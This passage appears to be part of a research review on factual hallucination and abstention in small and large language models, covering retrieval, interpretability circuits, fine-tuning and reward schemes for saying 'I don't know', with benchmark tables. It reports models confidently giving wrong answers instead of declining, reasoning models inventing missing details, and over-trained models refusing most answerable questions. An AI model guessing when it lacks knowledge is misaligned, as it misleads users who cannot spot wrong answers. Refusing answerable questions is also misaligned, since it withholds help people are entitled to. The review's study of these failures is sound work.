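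A contest problem contains everything needed to solve it except the method, and the same methods recur in many worked solutions. The model that the Jais team started from was pretrained on nearly 22 trillion tokens, and nearly 17% of that text consisted of problems with explicit reasoning, or about 1,000 tokens of worked reasoning per parameter. More text of this kind would not supply a fact such as the date on which a particular album was certified Gold.

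Longer thinking does little to make up for missing facts. Li compared 30 models with thinking on and off. Thinking raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average, mostly on questions of medium difficulty, and did not help on the most obscure ones.

### What search adds

A small model that reasons well might not need to remember many facts, because it could look them up. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison. It tested models on 2,104 closed-book questions and on a separate set for which the models had a search tool. The closed-book questions reflect what many users want to know, and Wikipedia contains all the answers, but the team kept only questions that were hard for a group of open models. The table shows accuracy for five of the 15 models.

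| Model | Closed-book questions | Questions with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| o4-mini | 20.5% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 15.8% | 67.3% |

GPT-5 mini was 40 points behind GPT-5 without search and 10 points behind with it. This suggests that search makes up for much of what a smaller model lacks, but the two columns use different questions, so the difference between them does not measure the gain from search. GPT-5 mini also abstains often, which lowers its closed-book accuracy. The companies do not disclose the sizes of these models, and the models may be far larger than any that run on a phone. Even with search, the three weaker models failed on about a third of the questions.

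### Deciding when to search

A search tool helps only if the model uses it. In May 2025, researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked three large models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None searched the web, and all three gave the wrong title and year.

A model that searches only when unsure must detect gaps in its own knowledge, and small models' stated confidence is a poor guide to those gaps. *When Not to Trust Language Models*, the PopQA paper, instead uses the popularity of a question's subject to decide when to search. Its program looks up obscure subjects, for which documents help most, and lets the model answer from memory about popular ones.

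Searching every time is simpler, but it can replace right answers with wrong ones. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, measured how search changes models' answers. The models first answered questions without passages. The questions came from Natural Questions and from HotpotQA, whose questions usually combine facts from two articles. The models then answered the same questions with passages from a search, or with a passage chosen because it contained the answer. The table shows the share of right answers for Qwen2.5-7B, the largest of the four compressed models, on 756 questions. The last row combines the other two rows.

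| Questions | No passages | Passages from search | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without passages (18.5% of the set) | 100% | 48.8% | 58.4% |
| Wrong without passages (81.5%) | 0% | 8.0% | 14.6% |
| All | 18.5% | 15.6% | 22.7% |

Ordinary search lowered accuracy by 3 points, and a passage containing the answer raised it by only 4. In a smaller test with a 3-billion-parameter model, telling the model to use the passages only if they helped made almost no difference. Pandey concludes that the main problem for models of this size is using documents rather than finding them.

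The experiment probably makes the models look worse than they are. A passage counted as containing the answer if the right words appeared in it, so if the question was about a bridge that opened in 1932, any passage that mentioned 1932 would qualify. A single passage also often holds only half of what the model needs to answer a HotpotQA question. Exact matching rejected right answers given in longer sentences, and more lenient grading raises the 14.6% to about 21%. The models date from 2024 and ran at four-bit precision.

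*Sufficient Context* (2024) offers a better way to set up such a test, by checking whether the documents are enough to infer the answer and grading responses as correct, abstained or hallucinated. Qwen2.5-7B declined or hedged in 24% of its failures. By that standard, some of these responses may have been reasonable, since declining or hedging is right when the passage does not answer the question.

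Finding the right document is a separate problem. In Pandey's study, the first five search results included a passage with the answer for only 16.3% of the questions, because the collection covered about 2% of English Wikipedia. For 500 PopQA questions, the search found no such passage. An app that carries a small library for offline use would have the same difficulty with obscure subjects, which the model is also least likely to know. A model that writes its own search terms can also search for the wrong person or place. These tests don't measure that error because a separate program did the searching.

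### Documents without the answer

When a search fails, the model should say so. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested this with three models of 3.8 to 8 billion parameters by giving them the same questions with different passages. When the passages lacked the answer and the models had been told to abstain in that case, they answered at most 3% of the questions. But when a well-written passage supported a wrong answer, they answered 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and the question set. Asking them to reason step by step before answering helped little.

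An explicit instruction can largely stop small models from answering when the documents lack the answer, but not when the documents are wrong. Wrong documents are common enough to matter, since the paper cites an estimate that about a quarter of the material retrieved from the web contains conflicting information. A model with few facts of its own also has little to check a false passage against.

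Supplying documents can be worthwhile even if it does not improve the answers. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that runs entirely on the device and retrieves passages from clinical guidelines. On a test of health questions, adding the passages lowered the score by 0.01 for a 4-billion-parameter model and by 0.10 for a 33-billion-parameter model. The developers think the larger model could already answer most of the questions and that the passages interfered with its answers. They kept the retrieval because it links each claim to a guideline passage that a nurse can read before acting on the answer.

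## Why models answer when they do not know

A model that lacks a fact could reply "I don't know", but many small models rarely do. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal found that these models hardly ever chose those words even from a list of options. One possible reason is that a model's calculations contain no signal that distinguishes questions it can answer from questions it can't. Another is that the signal exists but has too little influence on the reply, in which case developers might only have to strengthen it.

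### The margin between answering and abstaining

In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for such a signal in ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. They took 1,000 questions from each of three sets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable questions have no definite answer in one set, come with a passage that doesn't contain the answer in another, and are missing a document needed for the answer in the third.

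Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts these scores into probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues ran the models on a separate batch of unanswerable questions and collected the tokens that began abstentions such as "Unsure" or "Insufficient evidence". They treated every other token as the start of an answer. The commit-abstain margin is

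Δ = highest score of any answering token − highest score of any abstaining token.

The margin is the score of the strongest answering token minus that of the strongest abstaining token, so a positive margin favours answering. For one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25. Probabilities are proportional to e raised to the score, so the strongest answering token was about 26 times as probable as the strongest abstaining one. The margin covers only the first token, but its sign matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply 97.6% of the time.

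The models partly distinguished answerable questions from unanswerable ones. On average, a random answerable question had a higher margin than a random unanswerable one 81% of the time. Still, the margin favoured answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. The opposite error was at least as common, with the margin favouring abstaining on 32% of the answerable questions in the half reserved for testing. Simply making the models more cautious would therefore have reduced the first error but increased the second.

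### Switching components on and off

A language model consists of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a block called an MLP, which processes the information at each token separately. Every head and block adds its output to a running total, and the model computes its final scores from that total. The margin is therefore approximately a sum,

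Δ = κ + *v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ,

where each *v* is the contribution of one component and κ is a small remainder that comes from none of them. A positive contribution pushes towards answering and a negative one towards abstaining.

To find out which components the decision depends on, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They left the model's parameters unchanged and adjusted all the gates together, so that the margin rose on answerable questions and fell on unanswerable ones. From there they continued the adjustment twice, once with added pressure to open every gate and once with added pressure to close every gate. They sorted the components by how the gates responded:

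- If a gate stayed open despite the pressure to close, they called the component commitment-promoting, meaning that it favours answering.
- If a gate stayed closed despite the pressure to open, they called the component abstention-promoting.
- If a gate followed the pressure both times, they left the component out.

The components that remained make up the "Commit-Abstain Circuit". It contained between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's components, with a median of 5.2%.

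### Early pressure, late correction

On unanswerable questions, the contributions added up in favour of answering through the first 80% of the layers, even when the model went on to abstain. The total then dropped sharply if the model abstained, but otherwise kept rising until about 90% of the way through. By 60% to 70% of the depth, more than twice as many components promoting an answer had appeared as components promoting abstention, and the numbers evened out only near the end. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the correction comes late and is often too weak to reverse the earlier layers' push towards answering.

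They tested this by amplifying each group of components. When they multiplied the output of the answer-promoting components by up to three, the models answered 42% of unanswerable questions, up from 30%, and needless abstentions fell from 32% to 21%. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components reduced answers to unanswerable questions to 20% and raised needless abstentions to 42%. At a factor of ten, the answer-promoting components nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the abstention-promoting ones could not eliminate unsupported answers even at a factor of 1,000.

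Removing the answer-promoting components caused far more changes from abstaining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to abstaining (3.4%), the opposite of what one would expect. Nguyen and colleagues explain that these components also carry most of the information that separates answerable from unanswerable questions, and the margin did separate the two much less well after the removal. "Pressure to answer" is therefore a simplified description of what these components do.

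### A classifier that reads the circuit

The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict from the contributions of the circuit's individual components whether a question was answerable. It was right on 81.4% of the test questions, 12.2 points more than the sign of the margin was. A similar network given the same number of randomly chosen components did no better than the margin, so the choice of components mattered.

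Most of the gain came from fewer needless abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13% of answerable questions. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, which would be consistent with the published averages, the share of unanswerable questions that the models still answered fell only from about 30% to 25%. The classifier is therefore more useful for recovering good answers than for blocking unsupported ones, although a developer could shift the balance by changing its cutoff.

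About half of the gain carried over to two question sets that the classifier had not seen. On these sets, the classifier beat the margin by an average of 6.9 points, and it did so for all ten models and for two larger ones with 27 and 35 billion parameters.

The study covers only unanswerable questions, not answerable ones that the model gets wrong. A question about a real bridge, for example, has an answer, and nothing in its wording shows that the model doesn't know it. The circuit may or may not work the same way for such questions.

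### Recognizing a name

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal numbers down into features that people can interpret. Some features became active when a question named an athlete or film the model could recall facts about, and others when the name was unfamiliar. Changing these features could make a chat model refuse questions about familiar names.

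Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, before post-training. This suggests that post-training connects an existing signal to declining to answer. They also found that the features work partly by disrupting later attention heads that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the question, where the answer begins.

Anthropic researchers found a related mechanism in the company's model Claude. It makes Claude decline to answer by default, but switches off when Claude recognizes a name. The researchers suspect that wrong answers often arise when the mechanism switches off by mistake. This could explain wrong answers to obscure questions about famous people, such as the one about Carrie Underwood's album.

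### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

Post-training may also teach models to guess, apart from the incentive created by tests that count only right answers. For example, the training conversations might include the question "When did the bridge open?" with the answer "1931", a date the model has never learned. Training then rewards the model for giving a year it has no basis for. The model may learn the date, but it may also learn to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

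In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested part of this idea on PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not yet gone through post-training. Their questions came from a public database and asked, for example, where a place is or who founded an organization. To find out which facts the model already had, they collected 170 replies to each question, using different worked examples and both greedy decoding and sampling. They called a fact unknown if none of the replies was right, which was true of 36% of the questions.

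They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned few of the unknown facts and they did almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it did worse on test questions about other facts. The results roughly followed

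accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3*k* − 8.3*u*,

where accuracy is in per cent, and *k* and *u* are the known and unknown examples the model had learned, each as a share of the training set. If unknown facts made up half of the training set, learning all of them cost about 4 points.

Accuracy fell most when the model was trained only on unknown facts. After 50 passes, it was right on 55.8% of the test questions it had answered reliably before, compared with 98.4% for a copy trained for just as long on facts it already knew well. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of question absent from the training set.

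Gekhman and colleagues think the model learned to give answers unconnected to what it had stored. The evidence is indirect because they measured errors on facts the model had known, not how often it guessed at facts it lacked, and the fine-tuned model answered every question anyway. Ordinary forgetting could explain some of the lost accuracy. They also tested only one model, on short questions, without the variety of tasks in normal post-training.

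Later tests support the general concern. In one by Kang and colleagues, cited by Gekhman and colleagues, fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions as they had been trained to respond to unfamiliar examples, so they answered confidently if those examples had confident answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes another effect: after a model learns new facts, the names in those facts become more probable answers even in unrelated contexts. Llama 3's developers acted on such findings by choosing fine-tuning examples that agreed with what the model had learned in pretraining.

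Fine-tuning on plain question-answer pairs can also directly increase wrong answers. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025; not the SimpleQA team) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on one set of factual questions and tested it without search on four sets. The model stopped abstaining, and on average its wrong answers rose from 53.1% to 75.2% of all questions while its right answers fell from 32.1% to 24.8%.

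### Imitating a larger model

Small models may be especially likely to answer questions whose answers they have not learned, because the example conversations they are trained on often come from a larger model. The larger model may correctly say when a bridge was built because it has stored the year. The small model trains on the same answer without having stored the year. It can copy the answer's confident tone and format far more easily than the knowledge behind them.

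Gekhman and colleagues cite several researchers who suggested that training a small model on a larger model's answers may teach it to guess, but their own experiment used facts from a database instead. A direct test would train two copies of a small model on answers from the same larger model, limit one copy to facts it already knew, and compare how often each guesses. Until someone runs that test, the role of imitation is plausible but unmeasured. Imitation also need not cause this harm, since a small model can learn from examples in which the larger model declines to answer.

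### Reasoning training and scale

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models abstain across 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 unanswerable ones. Some questions rest on a false premise or have no known answer, and others leave out something essential. In one, the model must work out a dog's dose from a prescription of 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. For mathematics and science, the researchers stripped existing problems of everything but the final question. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A small judge model marked the responses, and its marks matched people's on 88% of a sample.

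Scale made almost no difference to average recall across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Among ten models without special reasoning training or with undisclosed training, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen 2.5 32B did best. Recall varied most by type of question, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details.

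Training two ordinary chat models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, for reasoning made them abstain 24% less on average. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, although much of their training was in those subjects. When a question lacked necessary information, the reasoning models often invented it and solved the resulting problem.

Tülu 3, a series of models with a version released after each stage of post-training, shows which stages can make a model less likely to abstain. Fine-tuning on example conversations and then on human preferences improved abstention for most types of question. But recall fell sharply on questions with missing background during the first of these stages, possibly because the training examples contained few such questions. The last stage also lowered recall. It rewards answers that a program can verify, much like a test that gives no credit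 for abstaining.

When the researchers raised the limit on the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model's thinking from 512 to 4,096 tokens, its accuracy rose but its abstentions stayed level or fell. Results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. This pattern does not hold for all reasoning models. In the earlier comparison of thinking settings, the Jais 3 models almost stopped abstaining on SimpleQA Verified when they thought less. The effect of extra thinking seems to depend on how developers trained the model.

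The models often expressed doubt in the text before the final answer, but still gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports the same gap inside reasoning models, which represent whether a problem has a solution but often fail to abstain when it has none. Telling models when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with few extra needless abstentions. Like the circuit study, AbstentionBench mostly covers questions that are faulty or have no answer, so a good score would not show that a model recognizes when it does not know an obscure date.

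### Fine-tuning on "I don't know"

The simplest way to teach a model to abstain is to change its training answers. A developer asks the model each training question many times and replaces the training answer with "I don't know" if the model never gets it right. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on a training set in which half of the facts were unknown to the model. With the original answers, the model got 43.0% of the test questions right and 57.0% wrong. With the replacements, it answered 58.7% of the questions and was right on 61.8% of those. Out of every 100 questions, it gave about 35 fewer wrong answers and about 7 fewer right ones. The replacements also removed almost all of the harm from long training.

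Those test questions resembled the training questions. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) also compared several training methods on new kinds of question. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, then also tested it on biomedical questions (BioASQ) and multiple-choice school science questions (ARC-Challenge). A larger model judged the answers. The table shows right and wrong answers per 100 questions; the rest are abstentions.

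| Training method | Searches: right | Searches: wrong | Biomedical: right | Biomedical: wrong | Science: right | Science: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 81.7 | 18.0 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 40.0 | 60.0 | 53.4 | 46.6 | 77.6 | 22.4 |
| Fine-tuning with "I don't know" | 24.8 | 18.4 | 27.9 | 6.5 | 10.3 | 1.9 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3 | 43.7 | 66.0 | 34.0 | 82.4 | 17.6 |
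| Separate reward for abstaining | 34.9 | 11.5 | 39.0 | 4.0 | 71.9 | 10.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 57.7 | 9.5 | 80.0 | 10.9 |

On the search questions, fine-tuning the model to say "I don't know" prevented 37 wrong answers but lost 14 right ones. On biomedical questions, it prevented about as many wrong answers but lost 28 right ones. On school science, it prevented 16 wrong answers and lost 71 right ones, because the model abstained on 88% of questions that it had mostly been able to answer.

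In this case the model carried over a habit of saying "I don't know" to new questions without the ability to tell when it should. Wei and colleagues saw the same thing with their own version of the method. On school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 83.0% to 2.4%, and the model abstained on 91.3% of them.

### A separate reward for abstaining

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model according to how its responses score. In the version both teams used, the model generates several responses to each training question. Training then makes the responses that scored above the group's average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

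Training that rewards only right answers gives a model no incentive to abstain. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, this training eliminated abstentions. It also raised right answers on the search questions from 38.7% to 56.3% and lowered wrong ones from 55.3% to 43.7%. Training that makes a model always answer can therefore reduce its wrong answers, if it also improves the model's recall of stored facts.

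The TruthRL method gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, then compares each score with the average for a group of responses to the same question. An abstention scores above this average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones. If a group has one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the average is −0.5, so training makes abstaining on that question more likely. With six right answers, one wrong one and one abstention, the average is about 0.63, so training makes abstaining less likely. The method thus applies the 50% threshold for a penalty of *L* = 1 without requiring the model to state its confidence.

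Wei and colleagues report that training greatly reduced wrong answers with little loss of right ones. Across four sets of questions, Llama 3.1 8B gave about 33 fewer wrong answers and 1 fewer right answer per 100 questions, while Qwen2.5-7B gave 49 fewer wrong answers and 4 fewer right ones. Only one of the four sets supplied training questions, so the behaviour transferred to the other three. It also transferred to school mathematics, where Llama's wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly.

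The size of the reward for abstaining affects how many right and wrong answers a model gives. In a version of the experiment that supplied documents with the questions, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 led to about 4 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions, but also about 6 fewer right ones. Lowering it to −0.5 instead led to about 8 more wrong answers and only 1 more right one.

When Gao and colleagues applied the same rewards to their own training questions, the models lost more right answers. Llama lost 4 right answers per 100 on the search questions and 17 on the biomedical ones. On the search questions, Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell from 23.0% to 11.9%, while its wrong answers fell from 44.5% to 5.1%. The difference in training questions alone may explain much of the gap between the two teams' results.

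Gao and colleagues also found that this training can fail completely. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and the abstentions always score higher. The model can drift towards abstaining on everything before it has learned which questions it can answer. Once all the responses in a group are abstentions, they all score the same and the model stops learning.

The KARL method bases the reward for abstaining on the model's group of responses to the same question. If at least one response is right, an abstention scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is right, an abstention scores 1. In the first part of training, KARL rewards only right answers on half of the questions, which keeps the model from becoming cautious too early. When the researchers did this for all questions in the first part, the model stopped abstaining and never started again.

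Llama trained with KARL gave 39 fewer wrong answers and 4 more right ones per 100 search questions than the untrained model. On biomedical questions it gave 34 fewer wrong answers and 2 more right ones, and on school science it gave 7 fewer wrong answers and 2 fewer right ones. Training on right answers alone would have raised its accuracy further. Compared with that training, KARL led to 27 fewer wrong answers on the search questions, but also about 14 fewer right ones.

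KARL penalizes abstaining if even one guess in a group is correct, so it allows more guessing than TruthRL's rewards do. Whether this helps depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, *L*. On the search questions, Llama's net result is 42.7 − 16.7*L* with KARL and 34.9 − 11.5*L* with TruthRL's rewards, so KARL is ahead until *L* reaches 1.5, after which the more cautious model is better.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also adjusts the reward for abstaining based on how the sampled responses turn out. This method beat fixed rewards on 17 of 31 question sets from AbstentionBench while keeping the original model's accuracy.

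### Selecting answers instead of retraining the model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a separate step that decides whether to show its answer. Terven and colleagues compared this approach with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B in October 2026. They tested every method at stated confidence thresholds of 65% and 85%, which correspond to penalties of about 1.9 and 5.7.

The simplest version is a confidence filter. The model writes an answer and then classifies it as "True" or "False". The program takes the probability of "True" relative to "False", corrects it using 500 questions with known answers, and shows the answer only if the corrected probability is above the threshold. The alternative is a learned selector, a copy of the model with a small set of additional parameters. Terven and colleagues trained the selector on 8,000 of the model's own answers to TriviaQA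 questions, labelled right or wrong. Its only inputs are the question and the proposed answer.

The table gives results per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates and averaged over the two thresholds. The reinforcement learning row shows the best of four variants.

| Method | TriviaQA: right | TriviaQA: wrong | Natural Questions: right | Natural Questions: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
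| Original model, told the threshold | 45.3 | 34.1 | 14.8 | 42.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.5 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| Confidence filter | 15.6 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 6.8 |
| Learned selector | 26.4 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 4.1 |

On TriviaQA, the selector gave about as many wrong answers as the filter and 11 more right ones. Compared with the original model, it avoided 30 wrong answers but lost 19 right ones, a heavy loss but worthwhile at these penalties. The advantage over the filter held in all three training runs and when the researchers rescored the results with labels from their review of 150 outputs. ChatGPT proposed each of those labels, and one person checked it.

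The results for reinforcement learning were inconclusive. Terven and colleagues tested three changes to the training, such as making the reward depend on the stated threshold. Each improved the score on average but worsened it in at least one of three training runs. Each run used only 504 questions, while Gao and colleagues used 19,200, so this is weak evidence against the method. Terven and colleagues also point out that if every sampled response to a question attempts an answer rather than abstaining, a higher threshold lowers all their scores by the same amount. The differences between the scores stay the same, so the model learns nothing about the threshold from that question.

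Smaller models may gain little from such training at high thresholds. In an earlier phase of the project, two models with 1.7 billion parameters went through reinforcement learning with a penalty for errors. Each then averaged slightly below zero on both question sets, so a program that always abstained would have scored higher.

The selector's skill only partly carried over to Natural Questions, which it had not seen in training. Its scores still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the filter's did, but only 57% of the answers it let through were right, below even the lower threshold. Its average score was −0.012, better than the filter's −0.031 but worse than the zero that a model would get by never answering.

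## Whether larger models are more reliable

A larger model can be more reliable than a smaller one because it has learned more facts or because it guesses less often when it hasn't learned the answer. Larger models have clearly learned more facts, but how often they guess depends more on their training than on their size. Some of the most capable models guess nearly every time they haven't learned the answer.

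### How much more larger models know

Among the open-weight models that Jackson and colleagues tested on AA-Omniscience in 2025, accuracy clearly rose with the number of parameters. The table shows roughly how much, using later results from *Jais 3* on the test's 600 public questions. It follows the Jais team's size groups, with the two smallest merged, and omits the Jais 3 models.

| Group | Models | Average accuracy | Lowest and highest hallucination rate |
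|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 to 5 billion parameters | 8 | 9% | 49% and 99% |
| About 7 to 12 billion | 7 | 13% | 23% and 96% |
| About 27 to 70 billion | 6 | 21% | 53% and 90% |
| Largest open-weight models | 4 | 27% | 8% and 88% |
| Closed frontier models | 3 | 60% | 46% and 94% |

Average accuracy rises from each size group to the next, but a large model can still be inaccurate. Jais-2-70B, an older Arabic-centred model, was right on only 11% of the questions. Hallucination rates vary so much within each group that the groups largely overlap.

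The extra knowledge that larger models have is mostly about moderately obscure facts. Li's test has seven levels of obscurity. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 7 percentage points of accuracy at the easiest level, 30 at the middle level and 2 at the most obscure. Small models can already answer many of the easiest questions, and even frontier models answered only about 22% to 28% of the most obscure ones correctly.

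Models of the same size can also differ in reliability. When Smith and colleagues asked models for scholarly references, Llama models consistently did better than expected for their size, while Gemma and Qwen models did worse.

Accuracy can understate a large model's knowledge. Li's score gives no credit for abstaining, so a model that abstains more often scores lower even if it has lost no knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 73.5% of Li's questions correctly, but Opus 4.8, two versions later, answered 61.9%. Li attributes the fall mainly to more frequent refusals. Adding a mild penalty for wrong answers largely reverses the ranking.

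Large models still get details wrong. Robertson and colleagues asked models for short descriptions of random subjects. Larger proprietary models were much better than models with 8 to 32 billion parameters at describing the right subject, but their error rate on the specific facts requested was only about 25% lower. For example, a large model may describe the right actor but give the wrong place of birth.

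### Guessing within a model family

Comparing models within one family removes most of the differences between developers. The next table shows results from *Jais 3* for three families on the same 600 questions. The last column is the share of answers that were right, excluding answers that were not clearly right or wrong.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
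| Qwen3.5-2B | 9.5% | 61% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 15.3% | 73% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 18.8% | 78% | 23% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.3% | 88% | 37% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 9.7% | 49% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 10.5% | 23% | 33% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 18.3% | 77% | 22% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 25.5% | 80% | 30% |
| Jais-3-0.9B | 4.8% | 15% | 25% |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 15.2% | 30% | 38% |
| Jais-3-7B | 14.8% | 19% | 48% |
| Jais-3-32B | 15.2% | 14% | 55% |
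| Jais-3-375B | 20.5% | 17% | 60% |

The hallucination rate rises with each increase in model size in the Qwen3.5 family. The two larger Gemma 4 models have much higher rates than the two phone models. The Jais 3 models show no trend with size, although the largest has more than 400 times as many parameters as the smallest.

A larger model may guess more because it recognizes more of the names in the questions. The research on familiar names described earlier suggests that recognizing a name can be enough to trigger an answer. The Jais 3 results show that training can prevent this, at least with thinking set to high effort.

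A larger model's answers can be more likely to be right even when it guesses more often. Qwen3.5-397B has a higher hallucination rate than Qwen3.5-2B, but 37% of its answers were right, compared with 15% of the smaller model's. For someone who has already received an answer, that share matters more than the hallucination rate.

Jackson and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a better net score than some models of similar or larger size. In their launch article, Jackson and colleagues note that Llama 3.1 405B beat larger versions of Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, because it guessed less. Some models with high scores on reasoning and programming tests had poor net scores, so general ability was no better a guide than size.

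### The 2024 study of GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM

The concern that larger models guess more received wide attention in September 2024, when Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable* in *Nature*. They studied OpenAI's GPT models, Meta's LLaMA models and the BLOOM models, which are open and were built by a large group of scientists. The tasks were addition, anagrams, questions about places, science questions and transforming data, such as rewriting a date. They compared the models' errors with how difficult people considered the tasks, and tested whether people could spot wrong answers.

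Larger and more refined models were more accurate. But they also avoided fewer questions, so wrong answers made up a larger share of the responses that were not accurate, according to *Nature*'s news report on the study. This share is essentially the hallucination rate as defined here. UPV (2024), the Valencian university that led the work, called the trend "alarming" and gave the change from GPT-3 to GPT-4 as an example.

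The team's press release, AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, describes several other findings:

- The models made fewer errors on tasks that people found easy, but they still made some. Newer models had improved mainly on hard tasks, so no level of difficulty was completely safe.
- People tend to decline more often as problems get harder, but the models did not.
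- Wording still mattered. A prompt that worked well on complex tasks could produce wrong answers on simple ones.
- People often accepted wrong answers to tasks they recognized as hard, even when they could reply "I'm not sure".

Futurism reports that participants misjudged whether an answer was right in 10% to 40% of cases. These misjudgments make it more harmful for a model to abstain less often, because users may not notice a wrong answer as they would a missing one.

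The study does not show that size itself causes guessing. The newer models were both larger and better at following instructions, so post-training may account for much of the change. An early model without post-training may also fail to answer because it continues the text with something else. If a later model gives a wrong answer instead, the hallucination rate rises, but the earlier response was not a sign of caution. Most of the tasks also differ from ordinary factual questions. An addition problem, for example, contains everything needed to solve it.

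Zhou and colleagues later tried OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. In one example, o1-preview unscrambled "tnelcccerneiumleoes" into "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". Anagrams may be unusually hard for language models because words are split into tokens. On some tasks from the hardest 1%, the o1 models typically spent 50 to more than 140 seconds reasoning and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The researchers call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the problems still occurred in the newer models, but not how often.

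### Frontier models now

Some frontier models now abstain much more often, while others hardly do. Frontier models' net scores on AA-Omniscience have also risen quickly. When the test launched in November 2025, the best net score was 4.8 and the highest accuracy was 39%. By about April 2026, the highest figures on Jackson and colleagues' results page were a net score of 33 and an accuracy of 57%. At the start of November 2026, they were 54 and 68%, even though most models score lower on the current edition of the test.

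The two records in November belonged to different models. According to Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. Its wrong-answer rate was therefore about 68 − 46 = 22%, and its hallucination rate about 22/32, or 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a hallucination rate of 11%. If *A* is its accuracy,

*A* − 0.11(1 − *A*) = 0.54,

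so *A* is about 59%, and it gave wrong answers to about 5% of the questions. Fable gave about 9 more right answers per 100 questions than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, so it was wrong on at most 4% of the questions. It was not among the top three for net score, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 48%. Argon therefore gave far fewer right answers than Fable. Companies do not disclose the sizes of these models, so we can learn little about the effect of size from the differences between them.

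*Jais 3* compares frontier models with a small one on the same tests. The table gives right and wrong answers per 100 questions, calculated from the published rates as before.

| Model | AA-Omniscience: right | AA-Omniscience: wrong | SimpleQA Verified: right | SimpleQA Verified: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5 | 27.8 | 72.2 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.2 | 16.5 | 75.2 | 24.8 |
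| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3 | 30.3 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 34.3 | 57.7 | 54.8 | 43.9 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B | 25.7 | 13.0 | 36.3 | 61.9 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 17.0 | 7.0 | 21.5 | 43.3 |
| Jais-3-375B | 20.5 | 13.8 | 3.0 | 6.3 |
| Jais-3-3.7B | 15.2 | 25.2 | 2.2 | 12.1 |

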